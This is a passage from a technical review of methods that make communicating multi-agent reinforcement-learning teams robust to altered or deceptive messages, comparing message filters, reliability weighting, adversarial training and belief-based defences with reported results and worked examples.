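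The filter processes messages between sending and aggregation. A detector outputs the probability that each message needs repair, and the filter randomly flags the message with that probability. A second network, the reconstructor, replaces each flagged message with an estimate of the original. The usual aggregation step then combines all the messages, so a designer can add the filter to many existing communication methods.

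Both networks examine one message at a time, without comparing it with other messages or with what the receiver can see. In the aeroplane test by Mitchell and colleagues, a hand-built check that also examined messages one at a time failed against an attacker that knew about the check.

Training the filter maximises

$$J_{\text{reward}} + \beta_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{x} \cdot \log h_d(m)\big] - \beta_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{m} - g_r(m))^2\big],$$

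where $h_d$ is the detector, $g_r$ the reconstructor and $m$ the message sent. The first term favours flagging decisions that give the team a high return under attack. The second favours agreement with the label $\hat{x}$, which states whether the attacker altered the message. The third penalises the distance between the repaired message and $\hat{m}$, the message the agent would have sent without the attack. A simulator can supply both $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{m}$, but a real team under attack has neither. Xue and colleagues also train the reconstructor on honest messages, which it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

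Repair can work only if the altered message still contains some trace of the original. With a squared penalty, the best possible reconstructor returns the average of all the originals that could have led to the message it received:

$$g_r^*(m) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{m} \mid m].$$

Suppose a robot's honest report of crowding is 0.30, and an attacker always averages the honest report with 0.90, so the robot sends 0.60. A reconstructor that has learned this rule can recover the honest report by computing $2 \times 0.60 - 0.90 = 0.30$. If the attacker instead replaces every report with 0.90, all the altered messages look the same, and the best repair is the average honest report, whatever this robot saw. The attackers that Xue and colleagues trained blend their changes with the honest message or add to it, so some information about the honest message usually survives. Yu and colleagues consider repair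 impractical because a useful message contains something the receiver does not know, and an attacker is free to replace it completely.

### Predators, cars and battles

Xue and colleagues tested three communication methods on different tasks. CommNet controlled three predators hunting six prey on a 7 by 7 grid. A catch earned 10 points and required two predators to attempt it at the same time. In one version, a failed attempt lost 0.5 points. TarMAC controlled up to five cars at one junction, or 20 on a map with four junctions. NDQ, a method that limits how much agents communicate, controlled units in two battles in the video game StarCraft II. In one, three exploding units had to strike together before their target could heal. In the other, a scout had to tell two fighters where the enemy was.

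For each task, the researchers trained the team, trained an attacker against it, froze the attacker and then trained the filter.

| Task | Clean | Attacked | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators, no penalty (return) | Baseline | 40% lower | Close to baseline |
| Predators, penalty for failed catches (return) | Baseline | 33% lower | Close to baseline |
| Cars, one junction (success rate) | 99.9% | 87.2% | 96.4% |
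| Cars, four junctions (success rate) | 94.9% | 88.8% | 93.2% |

In StarCraft, the attack sharply reduced the win rates, and the filter raised them again to about 60% and 55%. At the junctions, the filter restored about 73% of the lost success on both maps. The result for four junctions is weak because the 95% confidence intervals extend seven or eight points either side of the attacked and defended scores.

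Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and retrained the attacker. The predators' return fell by about 30% without the penalty and 20% with it, so the filter had lost most of its value. However, the original attacker had stopped training once the return reached a preset level. It might have done more harm with more training, which would make the filter look better by comparison. A retrained attacker also beat the filter in StarCraft.

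Further tests showed that both networks were necessary. The team did badly when the experimenters replaced the reconstructor with a random message generator, and also when they picked the message to repair at random. The experimenters did not compare repairing a flagged message with deleting it, so these tests don't show how much the repair adds.

### Attackers and filters in the same game

To withstand attackers that adapt, Xue and colleagues trained several filters and several attackers against each other. They treated the contest as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the team gains the attacker loses. The aim is to find the defence $\zeta$ that does best against the attack $\xi$ that hurts it most:

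$$\max_{\zeta} \min_{\xi} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \xi, \zeta\Big].$$

Suppose there are two filters and two attackers, and the team's return for each pairing is as follows.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Filter 2 | 25 | 35 |

A team that always uses filter 1 can expect only 20 against attacker B, and one that always uses filter 2 can expect only 25 against attacker A. If the team uses filter 1 a third of the time and filter 2 otherwise, it averages 30 against either attacker. This mixture and an even mixture of the two attackers form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

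The method, R-MACRL, builds such a table step by step. It finds the equilibrium mixtures of the attackers and filters already in the table, trains a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, and adds both to the table. It repeats this until training finds no better attacker or filter. A trained network only approximates the best response, so a stronger attacker may still exist. The mixture of filters also protects the team only if the attacker cannot tell which filter is in use.

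Compared with a single filter, the mixture raised the expected return in all six tasks, by 2% to 11%. The largest gain was for predators with the penalty, from 31.91 to 35.38. These figures are hard to compare across experiments because they depend on which attackers are in the list. The preprint, *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), includes tests with two attackers that did not coordinate. The cars at one junction scored −0.70 with two attackers, far better than their −4.08 with one. For predators without the penalty, the mixture's advantage with two attackers was well within the margin of error (41.64 against 41.25).

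### Letting each message argue for an action

Yu and colleagues start from what the receiver already knows. If a message reports a target in a place the receiver has just searched, the receiver has good reason to doubt it. But many communication networks pass messages together through several nonlinear layers, which makes one message's effect on the decision difficult to measure or reduce.

Their method, ADMAC, therefore keeps the messages separate until the final step. Agent $i$ gives each possible action a score based on its own experience, and each message adds to or subtracts from those scores:

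$$v_i = f_{BP}(h_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} w_i(m_j)\, f_{MP}(o_i, m_j), \qquad p_i[k] = \frac{e^{v_i[k]}}{\sum_{l} e^{v_i[l]}} .$$

Here $o_i$ is the agent's current observation and $h_i$ is its memory of past observations. The network $f_{BP}$ produces the agent's own scores, $f_{MP}$ produces the scores from one message, and $p_i[k]$ is the probability of action $k$. The weight $w_i(m_j)$, between 0 and 1, is the estimated reliability of the message.

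For example, a robot's own evidence may favour going left by 1 point. An honest message adds another point for left, and a false one adds 4 points for right. If both messages have full weight, the robot goes right with probability 0.88. If the false message has a weight of 0.1 instead, the probability falls to 0.17, close to the 0.12 it would be without that message.

Yu and colleagues prove that if a message favours one action above all others, raising the message's weight always makes that action more likely. This is because dividing the numerator and denominator of $p_i[k]$ by that action's score leaves a denominator whose other terms all shrink as the weight grows. The result does not cover actions in the middle of a message's ranking, and it sets no fixed limit on a message's influence. A message that added 40 points for "right" would still add 4 at a weight of 0.1. In practice, the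 network and the permitted range of messages limit how large the scores can become.

Because messages are kept separate, the effect of one message on the scores cannot depend on another. A robot can therefore combine "the key is in room 3" with "the door needs a key" only by adding two sets of scores. The memory $h_i$ records only observations, so a false message cannot corrupt it, but the robot also keeps no record of a true warning and relies on the sender to repeat it.

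### Labels based on usefulness

The reliability estimator is a network that reads the receiver's memory, its observation and one message, and outputs the weight. Yu and colleagues train it on labels that measure whether a message helps, not whether it is true. Let $k^*$ be the action the agent would most probably choose if no message had been altered. With $K$ possible actions, a message counts as reliable if

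$$f_{MP}(o_i, m_j)[k^*] > \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} f_{MP}(o_i, m_j)[k],$$

that is, if it scores the best action above its average score for all actions. An altered message that happens to support the best action counts as reliable, and an honest one that supports a poor action does not. The rule assumes that the team has already learned to act well.

Training therefore starts with an ordinary team and no attacks. The researchers then record about 300,000 examples, replacing some messages with random values and others with values computed to make the best action less likely. The main text gives the share of each kind as a third, but the appendix implies a quarter. The estimator learns to predict the labels from these examples.

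The tests used teams of five. In Food Collector, agents broadcast the coordinates of food that belongs to others, in a format the designers fixed. Predator Prey had a stationary prey on a 10 by 10 grid. In Treasure Hunt, each agent has the location of its own treasure but needs another agent to collect it. An attacker altered each message with a set probability, either by adding noise or by using one of three methods to search for a harmful message. The estimator was not trained on any of these four attacks, although the three searches had the same aim as one attack used in training.

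Yu and colleagues plot the time teams took to finish, averaged over 500 episodes for each of five training runs, but give no table of scores. ADMAC had the best overall results. In Predator Prey it was also faster than TarMAC when every message was honest. Training the whole policy against attacks slightly slowed teams that were not under attack, and a defence that takes the consensus of the messages slowed them badly. When attackers altered 30% of messages, an estimator that labelled every message correctly did better than the learned one, so mistakes in judging messages worsened ADMAC's results.

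These attacks are milder than what a traitor in the team could do. The attacker alters each message independently, so no sender lies throughout, and when it searches for a harmful change, it aims to spoil only the next action. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages contain information that only the sender has, a weakness it shares with the Gaussian process filter.

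### The cost of a mistake

Rejecting an honest message discards its information. Suppose two trusted robots report a corridor's crowding as 0.25, and a filter flags a third report of 0.90. The third report has a 30% chance of being honest and correct, and otherwise the true value is 0.25. The loss is the squared error of the receiver's estimate.

| Response | Estimate | Loss if the report is honest | Loss if it is false | Average loss |
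|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe it | 0.90 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Reject it | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Repair it wrongly, as 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Give it a weight of 0.3 | 0.445 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

A bad repair can be worse than a rejection because the receiver gets a new false report and trusts it fully. Training the reconstructor to leave honest messages alone reduces this danger but may not remove it. The detector and the reconstructor work from the same single message, so a message that misleads the detector may well mislead the reconstructor too. However, only a good repair can recover what the sender really saw.

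In this example, the best weight is always the probability that the message is honest, and using it gives a lower average loss than fully believing or rejecting the message. But that probability has to be estimated well. If an attacker can raise the weight to 0.9, the average loss rises to 0.24, nearly twice the loss from rejecting the message. Ten false messages at a weight of 0.1 also have as much influence as one at full weight.

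Averaging actions is dangerous when the choice is between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, because the average can steer straight into it. ADMAC avoids this by averaging the scores for each action and then choosing one action, but it works only with a fixed list of actions. Yu and colleagues leave continuous movement to future work.

In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) discuss both learned filters among earlier defences and object that such approaches typically add stages to communication, which increases the resources needed to train and run teams.

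### Later tests by other researchers

In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) added R-MACRL to two newer communication methods. They tested against a learned attacker with knowledge of its victim's reward and a simpler one that sent random messages within the valid range. The table shows the percentage of tasks that teams of seven to ten agents completed using T2MAC, the first of the two methods.

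| Condition | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no filter | 81.2 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 88.6 |
| Clean, R-MACRL | 80.9 | 84.9 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Learned attack, no filter | 27.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| Learned attack, R-MACRL | 33.2 | 39.8 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
| Random messages, no filter | 32.1 | 37.7 | 43.6 | 39.1 |
| Random messages, R-MACRL | 36.7 | 42.6 | 49.1 | 40.2 |

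Under the learned attack, R-MACRL recovered between 1% and 17% of the lost performance, compared with about 73% in the original traffic test. With the second communication method, I2C, it added 2.5 to 7.2 percentage points. The small clean losses with T2MAC show the cost of false alarms, and Ma and colleagues attribute the one in StarCraft to changes the filter made to correct messages. (With I2C, clean performance fell slightly in two tasks and rose slightly in the other two.)

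R-MACRL did little better against random messages, so an adaptive attacker cannot fully explain its poor performance. A random message contains no information about the one it replaced, so the reconstructor may have had no basis for recovering the original. Ma and colleagues compared R-MACRL with their own method, which trains the communication policy against an adversary and reached 60.4% to 70.4% under the learned attack. A team with more interest in R-MACRL might have tuned it better, but the gap between the methods is large.

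ADMAC also did badly in *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained each team, then trained new attackers to do it as much harm as possible through messages, and reported the share of its clean performance that each team kept. They also tested recursive training, which trains agents and attackers in turn, repeatedly. They took this method from Xue and colleagues but did not present it as a test of the full repair filter. The paper's own method is a fixed protocol in which agents exchange yes-or-no proposals over several rounds before acting together.

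| Task | ADMAC | Recursive training | Fixed protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 honest agents | 25.6% | 0% | 96.1% |
| Predator-prey, 5 honest agents | 14.0% | 3.7% | 97.9% |
| Predator-prey, 20 honest agents, 4 needed per catch | 54.1% | 16.5% | 100% |
| Hallway, 3 honest agents | 6.4% | 0% | 96.7% |
| Hallway, 10 honest agents | 7.4% | Training failed | 100% |
| StarCraft, exploding units | 64.5% | 20.4% | 98.4% |

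The fixed protocol has an advantage here because Mao and colleagues designed it for tasks in which several agents must act at the same moment, and it does not apply to other tasks. The percentages also don't measure how well a team performs without an attacker, so a team that ignored every message would score 100%. Even so, a team that keeps 6% of its performance with one attacker present has very little protection.

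Mao and colleagues think ADMAC failed because its estimator was trained on particular kinds of attack. The tasks may also have contributed. In Hallway, several agents must arrive at the same time, so the most important message is a teammate's statement that it is about to move. The receiver's own observations and memory give it little to check that statement against, which is the weakness Yu and colleagues had acknowledged. If the tasks did contribute, training the estimator on a wider range of attacks would only partly help.

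## Training policies to withstand bad messages

Designers can train a team to cope with false messages instead of screening messages after the team is trained. The usual approach is adversarial training, in which an attacker alters messages while the agents learn how to interpret them and how far to act on them. How well this works depends heavily on the attacker. For example, the recursive training that Mao and colleagues tested gave teams very little protection. Other methods use more varied attackers, limit how much any message can influence a decision, or teach each agent to judge its teammates.

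### What a team learns from disturbed messages

Suppose a robot wants to know how far away its goal is. Its own estimate has an average squared error of 4, a teammate's honest message has one of 1, and the two errors are independent. If the robot takes a weighted average with weight $w$ on the message, its average loss is

$$L(w) = 4(1-w)^2 + v\,w^2, \qquad w^* = \frac{4}{4+v},$$

where $v$ is the average squared error of the message and $w^*$ is the best weight. With honest messages, the best weight is 0.8. If an attacker adds noise that raises $v$ to 4, the best weight drops to 0.5.

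| What the robot trained on | Loss, honest messages ($v=1$) | Loss, disturbed ($v=4$) | Loss, strongly disturbed ($v=16$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages (weight 0.8) | 0.80 | 2.72 | 10.40 |
| Disturbed messages (weight 0.5) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| No messages (weight 0) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Training on disturbed messages makes performance drop less under attack, but lowers it somewhat when messages are clean. It also prepares the robot for only one strength of attack. When the noise is much stronger than in training, the robot does worse than if it had ignored its teammate.

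A neural network can do better than a fixed weight if something in the situation reveals which messages are wrong. But it can learn only the clues that attackers leave during training, so the choice of those attackers matters a great deal.

### Twenty attackers instead of one

A team that trains against one attacker may learn a countermeasure that works only against that attacker. To avoid this, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*, trained teams against a changing population of 20. Their method, MA3C, lets each attacker alter every message in the team, and alter it differently for each receiver:

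$$\hat{m}_{ij} = m_{ij} + \xi_{ij}, \qquad \lVert \hat{m} - m \rVert_1 = \epsilon .$$

Here $m_{ij}$ is the message from agent $i$ to agent $j$, $\xi_{ij}$ is the change to it, and $\epsilon$ limits the total size of the changes. Yuan and colleagues argue that without a limit, an attacker could be so destructive that no defence would work.

Yuan and colleagues split each attacker into as many parts as the team has agents. Each part receives one sender's observations and alters only that sender's messages. In a team of ten, each part handles nine messages, whereas a single network would have to choose the changes to all 90. The parts share a reward, the negative of the team's, and learn to cooperate as any other team would. In both tasks where the researchers compared the two designs, the split attacker did more damage than a single network.

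A population of attackers is useful only if the attackers differ. Yuan and colleagues compare attackers by how they change the team's behaviour, since two attackers could add different numbers to the messages and still cause the same mistake. An encoder network summarises ten recorded runs of the attacked team as a vector. They train a second network to predict each next state from the current state and this vector, so the vector must capture how the team behaves under that attack.

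At each update, the method further trains a quarter of the attackers in the population. If a new attacker's vector is far enough from all the others, it replaces the oldest attacker. If it is close to an existing one, the method keeps whichever of the two does more damage. The method alternates these updates with training the team against attackers drawn at random from the population.

The team maximises its average return over the population of attackers, so it may neglect a rare but very damaging attack. Suppose one policy earns 90 against each of three attackers and 10 against a fourth, while another earns 65 against each of the four. Training favours the first policy because it averages 70 rather than 65, even though one attacker almost always defeats it.

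### How well the population worked

Yuan and colleagues used tasks in which one missing or false message can ruin the outcome. In Hallway, agents start at random places in separate corridors and must reach the end at the same moment. In two StarCraft II battles, a scout must guide two or ten fighters to the enemy. In Gold Panner, one of three agents can see the gold, and all three must gather there to load it. In the main tests, the agents simply broadcast their observations.

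One comparison team trained without attacks, and another trained with random noise. A third trained against a single attacker that kept learning and against saved copies of its earlier versions. A fourth trained against a population of attackers chosen without regard to diversity. The table shows average success rates over five training runs.

| Training and test | Hallway, 2 corridors | Hallway, 3 corridors | StarCraft, 2 fighters | StarCraft, 10 fighters | Gold, 4 regions | Gold, 9 regions |
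|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, honest messages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| MA3C, honest messages | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary, attacked | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Random noise, attacked | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Single attacker, attacked | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Population without diversity, attacked | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
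| MA3C, attacked | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

In the three-corridor hallway, the attack took the ordinary team from perfect performance to near-total failure, while the MA3C team's performance barely fell. With honest messages, the MA3C team did only slightly worse than the ordinary team. The battle with ten fighters provides little evidence about any of the defences, because the attackers barely harmed even the ordinary team.

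The evidence for diversity is mixed. Diversity made a clear difference in the battle with two fighters, but in Gold Panner the team that trained against a single attacker and its old versions did exactly as well as the MA3C team. Their standard deviations are also identical, so a copying error is possible. In the two-corridor hallway, the other adversarially trained teams had standard deviations of around 0.4 between runs, so some runs must have failed almost completely while others succeeded.

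Other tests on Gold Panner suggest that the attackers' training matters more than their number. Populations of five attackers worked about as well as larger ones, but untrained attackers gave little protection. In the four-region version, the team lost 19% of its clean performance with a simpler encoder for comparing attackers, and 7% with the full encoder.

Some of the learned attacks were deceptive. In the battle with two fighters, one attacker altered the scout's messages to report a false enemy position, and both fighters went there. Another attacker left one fighter wandering while its partner fought alone.

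The tests favoured MA3C somewhat, because Yuan and colleagues produced the test attackers with the same technique that MA3C uses. The score is an average over 20 attackers from five stages of training, so it includes weaker, early attackers and does not show how the team would do against the strongest one. The attackers could also change messages only within a limit, whereas a hostile member can replace its whole message.

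Yuan and colleagues raised the limit to as much as eight times its training value in StarCraft and four times in Gold Panner. Every method did worse as the changes grew, as in the goal-distance example, but MA3C generally held up better than the others. With some further training, MA3C teams also adapted to much larger changes better than teams that started from scratch.

### Keeping only what helps the decision

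Another approach limits how much of the incoming information can reach a decision at all. In 2024, Ding, Du and colleagues, in *Learning Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Communication via Graph Information Bottleneck*, applied this idea to teams that communicate through a GNN. Their method, MAGI, trains the network to minimise

$$-I(Y;M) + \beta\, I(D;M).$$

$D$ is the full input to the GNN, made up of the agents' features (the vectors they share) and the table of links. $M$ is the combined vector that a receiver holds after aggregation, and $Y$ is the action it selects. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are unrelated. The first term rewards combined vectors that are informative about which action to take. The second penalises any other information they carry, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The objective doesn't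 include an attack, so the designer doesn't have to guess what an attacker will do.

In each round of communication, the receiver computes attention weights for its neighbours and samples a few of them, using the weights as probabilities. It adds up their features and uses the total to compute a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the combined vector. It then samples the vector from these distributions. The randomness makes compression possible, because a larger $\sigma$ makes a number less precise.

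### Two quantities nobody can compute directly

Neither mutual information in the objective is practical to calculate. The second is

$$I(D;M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(M \mid D)}{V(M)}\right].$$

The network supplies $P(M \mid D)$, but $P(M)$ is an average over every situation the team could be in. A variational bound replaces $P(M)$ with a simpler distribution $V(M)$. The bound exceeds the true value by the KL divergence from $P(M)$ to $V(M)$, which is never negative, so minimising the bound keeps the true value low.

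With a GNN, this bound splits into two penalties. One measures how far the probabilities of choosing each neighbour are from equal. The other compares the distribution of each combined vector with a mixture of normal distributions that all agents share.

The objective rewards a high $I(Y;M)$, so here the network needs a lower bound:

$$I(Y;M) \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{V_1(Y \mid M)}{V_2(Y)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{P(Y)P(M)}\left[\frac{V_1(Y \mid M)}{V_2(Y)}\right].$$

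$V_1$ is a small network that guesses the action from the combined vector, and the last average treats actions and vectors as unrelated. (The paper prints a plus sign before the last term, which must be a slip. If the vectors really were unrelated to the actions and $V_1$ equalled $V_2$, the bound would then be 2, although the true value is 0.)

Ding and colleagues set $V_2(Y)$ to the true distribution of actions, so the last average equals 1 and cancels the 1 at the start. This leaves a constant and the average log-probability that $V_1$ assigns to the selected action. Raising the bound therefore amounts to training an ordinary classifier. The complete loss adds these terms, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual reinforcement-learning loss.

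### Why compression can remove harm, and when it can't

A simplified case shows what the penalty does. Suppose $V$ is a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty for one number in the combined vector is then

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

If the number is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on a teammate's battery level, and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. If the battery level doesn't affect what the receiver should do next, encoding it adds this penalty without improving the receiver's choice of action. Training therefore moves towards $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every battery level, where the penalty is zero. An attacker can then no longer affect the receiver by changing the reported battery level.

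Now suppose the same number encodes whether an enemy is on the left or the right. This information is useful enough to justify some penalty, but the number need not be precise. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the penalty falls to about 0.8, and the sign is still correct about 98% of the time. The noise masks small disturbances. However, if an attacker flips the report from left to right, the false report gets through as easily as a true one would. Compression doesn't prevent this because it removes variation that is irrelevant to the action, while the lies most useful to an attacker concern relevant information.

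The penalty on neighbour choice has a similar strength and weakness. With four neighbours, the penalty is zero when all have equal probability and about 1.2 when one has 97% and the others 1% each. This makes it harder for one sender to take over a receiver's attention, which was possible with the sender-written signatures in TarMAC, but it also penalises a receiver for concentrating on the one neighbour that can see the fire.

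### Noise, broken links and large battles

Ding and colleagues added random noise to the shared features and changed the links between agents. Removing links at random did little harm, so they used a gradient-based search to find more damaging changes. They compared MAGI with TarMAC, QMIX (which has no communication) and MAGIC (another GNN method that learns when to communicate and whom to address). None of these three baselines was designed to defend against attacks.

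The clearest evidence for compression comes from removing it. The table gives the percentage of StarCraft battles that the team won under attack.

| Battle | MAGI without compression | Full MAGI |
|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 60.1 | 82.9 |
| MMM3 | 42.8 | 57.8 |
| 8m vs 9m | 68.1 | 92.6 |
| 1o2r vs 4r | 71.2 | 86.0 |
| 2c3s5z | 69.4 | 93.0 |

Compression added 15 to 24 percentage points. All these scores come from teams under attack, so some of the gain could reflect better overall performance rather than greater robustness.

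In a separate comparison on MMM3, Ding and colleagues used three attacks, two that changed both features and links and one that changed only links. MAGI won 65–71% of battles, MAGIC 49–56%, and TarMAC 39–45%. With noise and altered links, MAGI won 71.3%, compared with 57.8% in the table for the same battle and the same general kind of attack. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the noise may have been stronger in one of the tests.

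MAGI also led in larger battles with 30, 40 and 50 agents. With 50, its average reward was 1.32, compared with 1.14 for MAGIC and 1.09 for TarMAC.

These results against noise and damaged links are good, but they are weaker evidence that a policy can withstand a lying teammate. Random noise affects useful and useless features alike, and compression is well suited to removing the useless ones. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on the features that compression keeps.

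### Acting on beliefs about teammates

MA3C and MAGI make an agent more robust without having it identify which teammates are hostile. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) instead gives each agent a running estimate of which teammates are hostile and a policy that depends on it. The attacker mainly takes over a teammate's actions. The formal model has no messages, so the agents must judge one another by what they observe.

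At the start of each episode, every agent receives a hidden type $\theta^i$, which is 0 if it is cooperative and 1 if it is hostile. Li and colleagues allow at most one hostile agent, whose type is fixed for the episode and who may take any action at any time. An agent's belief, $b^i = p(\theta \mid H^i)$, is the probability it gives to each combination of types, given its own history $H^i$ of observations and actions.

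Earlier methods trained a policy to do well on average over the possible types, without updating that average during an episode. Li and colleagues call this ex ante robustness and call their own version ex interim:

$$\text{ex ante:}\quad \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid H)} \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big], \qquad \text{ex interim:}\quad \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid H,\, b)} \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big].$$

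$V_\theta(s)$ is the team's expected return from state $s$ when the types are $\theta$, and $\hat\pi$ is the hostile agent's policy. The agent prepares for the most harmful attacker in both versions, but it uses what it has learned about its teammates only in the second.

For example, suppose a robot can join a teammate in an attack, which earns 10 if the teammate is cooperative and loses 10 if it is hostile. Acting alone earns 4 either way. If one teammate in five is hostile, joining earns 6 on average, so a robot that never updates its belief always joins and loses 10 whenever the teammate is hostile. Joining is better only when the probability of hostility is below 0.3. If the teammate does something that a hostile agent is three times as likely to do as a cooperative one, Bayes' rule raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.43, and the robot should act alone. A robot that always knew its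 teammate's type would average 8.8.

Exact use of Bayes' rule would require each agent to know the others' policies, which Li and colleagues do not assume once the team is in use. They therefore train a network to estimate the types from an agent's history. The simulator supplies the true types as labels, and the loss is the usual one for yes-or-no predictions:

$$-\theta \log p(\theta \mid H^i) - (1-\theta)\log\big(1 - p(\theta \mid H^i)\big).$$

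The hostile policy learns on a faster timescale than the team, so the team always trains against a response close to the most harmful one. Li and colleagues prove that this procedure converges under certain assumptions. They also prove that, as episode length approaches infinity, a policy that uses beliefs does at least as well against the worst attacker as one that doesn't. The second proof requires beliefs to converge to the agents' true types. That may not happen in a real battle, which is short and in which a hostile agent may act like a good teammate until betrayal would do the most damage.

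### Decoys and false help

Li and colleagues tested the method in a small matrix game, a food-collecting task with four agents, and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. With one marine hostile, the battle is effectively three against three. They trained each method five times and attacked each agent in turn, giving 20 attacks per method in each of the two larger tasks. The comparisons included ordinary multi-agent methods, a defence built for false observations, the same method without beliefs, and an ideal version that knew the agents' true types.

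Against attackers trained to do the most harm, the method with beliefs came close to the highest reward possible under attack and matched the ideal version. Without an attacker, it performed similarly to ordinary training. Averaged over all attack types, its reward exceeded the baselines' by 5.8% in the matrix game, 5.9% in food collection and 25.5% in StarCraft.

The recorded battles show how an agent can mislead others without sending a message. Under one ordinary method, the hostile marine walked away from the fight and two others followed, leaving the last marine to face three enemies. The version without beliefs was misled more subtly. When the hostile marine moved forward, two wounded marines apparently took this as help and retreated, exposing a weaker marine that the enemy then killed. With beliefs, healthy marines shielded wounded ones and the team concentrated its fire, despite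 the hostile marine among them.

An agent could also use beliefs of this kind to decide how much to trust a teammate's messages. They would work best when a liar also acts suspiciously, but the attacker in Xue and colleagues' tests did not. To detect a liar like that, a belief network would also need to take the messages as input and compare them with what happened afterwards.

### Depending less on a few channels

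If most of a team's communication passes through a few channels, an attacker needs to corrupt only those. Ma and colleagues counted how often agents communicated under T2MAC and found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the traffic. Their method, DMAC, trains an adversary to block the channels that matter most, then retrains the team with those channels blocked.

The adversary decides separately for each pair of agents whether to block their channel, which makes 36 decisions for the nine agents in StarCraft. Its reward grows as the team's reward falls, but shrinks with every channel it blocks. Without this penalty, it could block every channel, which would not reveal which ones were important. Once the team can no longer rely on the channels it used most, it has to find other ways to share the same information.

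The table shows the percentage of tasks that teams completed with I2C, in which each agent learns whether to communicate with each of the others.

| Condition | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages, ordinary training | 76.9 | 80.1 | 85.2 | 82.4 |
| Honest messages, DMAC | 79.4 | 83.6 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
| Learned attack, ordinary training | 22.4 | 24.3 | 37.7 | 32.5 |
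| Learned attack, DMAC | 58.3 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 62.5 |
| Random messages, ordinary training | 27.4 | 30.8 | 38.2 | 35.7 |
| Random messages, DMAC | 66.4 | 68.2 | 70.1 | 71.9 |

DMAC at least roughly doubled the success rate under attack and did not reduce performance with honest messages. The improvement with honest messages may be partly due to the additional training. Communication also became more evenly spread across channels. With T2MAC in StarCraft, the standard deviation of use across channels fell from 14.0 to 9.0, while average use barely changed (28.6 before and 28.4 after).

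A team that spreads communication across more of its members loses less when one channel fails, but each member may also hear from more liars. In these tests the benefit was clearly larger, though the I2C teams still lost about a quarter of their clean performance under attack.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to cope when cooperation itself breaks down. They repeatedly divide the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and measure how strongly the second influences the first:

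$$I(o_{t+1}^{G_1}, a_t^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid \tau_t) = I(o_{t+1}^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid a_t^{G_1}, \tau_t) + I(a_t^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid \tau_t).$$

Here $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions and $\tau_t$ for the history so far. The first term on the right measures how much the second group's actions change what the first group sees next. The other measures how closely the two groups coordinate their actions.

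The attacker reduces the first term by setting the most informative numbers in the first group's observations to zero. In a StarCraft example with one agent in the first group and seven in the second, it zeroed the numbers that showed the agent where the other seven were. It reduces the second term by changing actions. It aims to cut the groups off from each other, whereas most earlier attackers choose whatever most lowers the expected reward.

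Lee and colleagues report that teams trained this way were more robust than those from earlier methods under a range of attacks, and did much better when some agents were missing. The attack works on observations and actions rather than messages. Training against it therefore prepares an agent to manage without its teammates, as it must once it stops believing them, but doesn't teach it when to stop believing them.

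### When the attack is not the one the team trained for

A defence that works only against the attacks used in training is of limited use, since a real team rarely knows which attacks it will face. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that existing adversarial training often overfits to the disturbed observations used in training. The tests by Yuan and colleagues show the same problem with messages. In the three-corridor hallway, the team trained with random noise succeeded every time under random noise but only 13% of the time against learned attackers.

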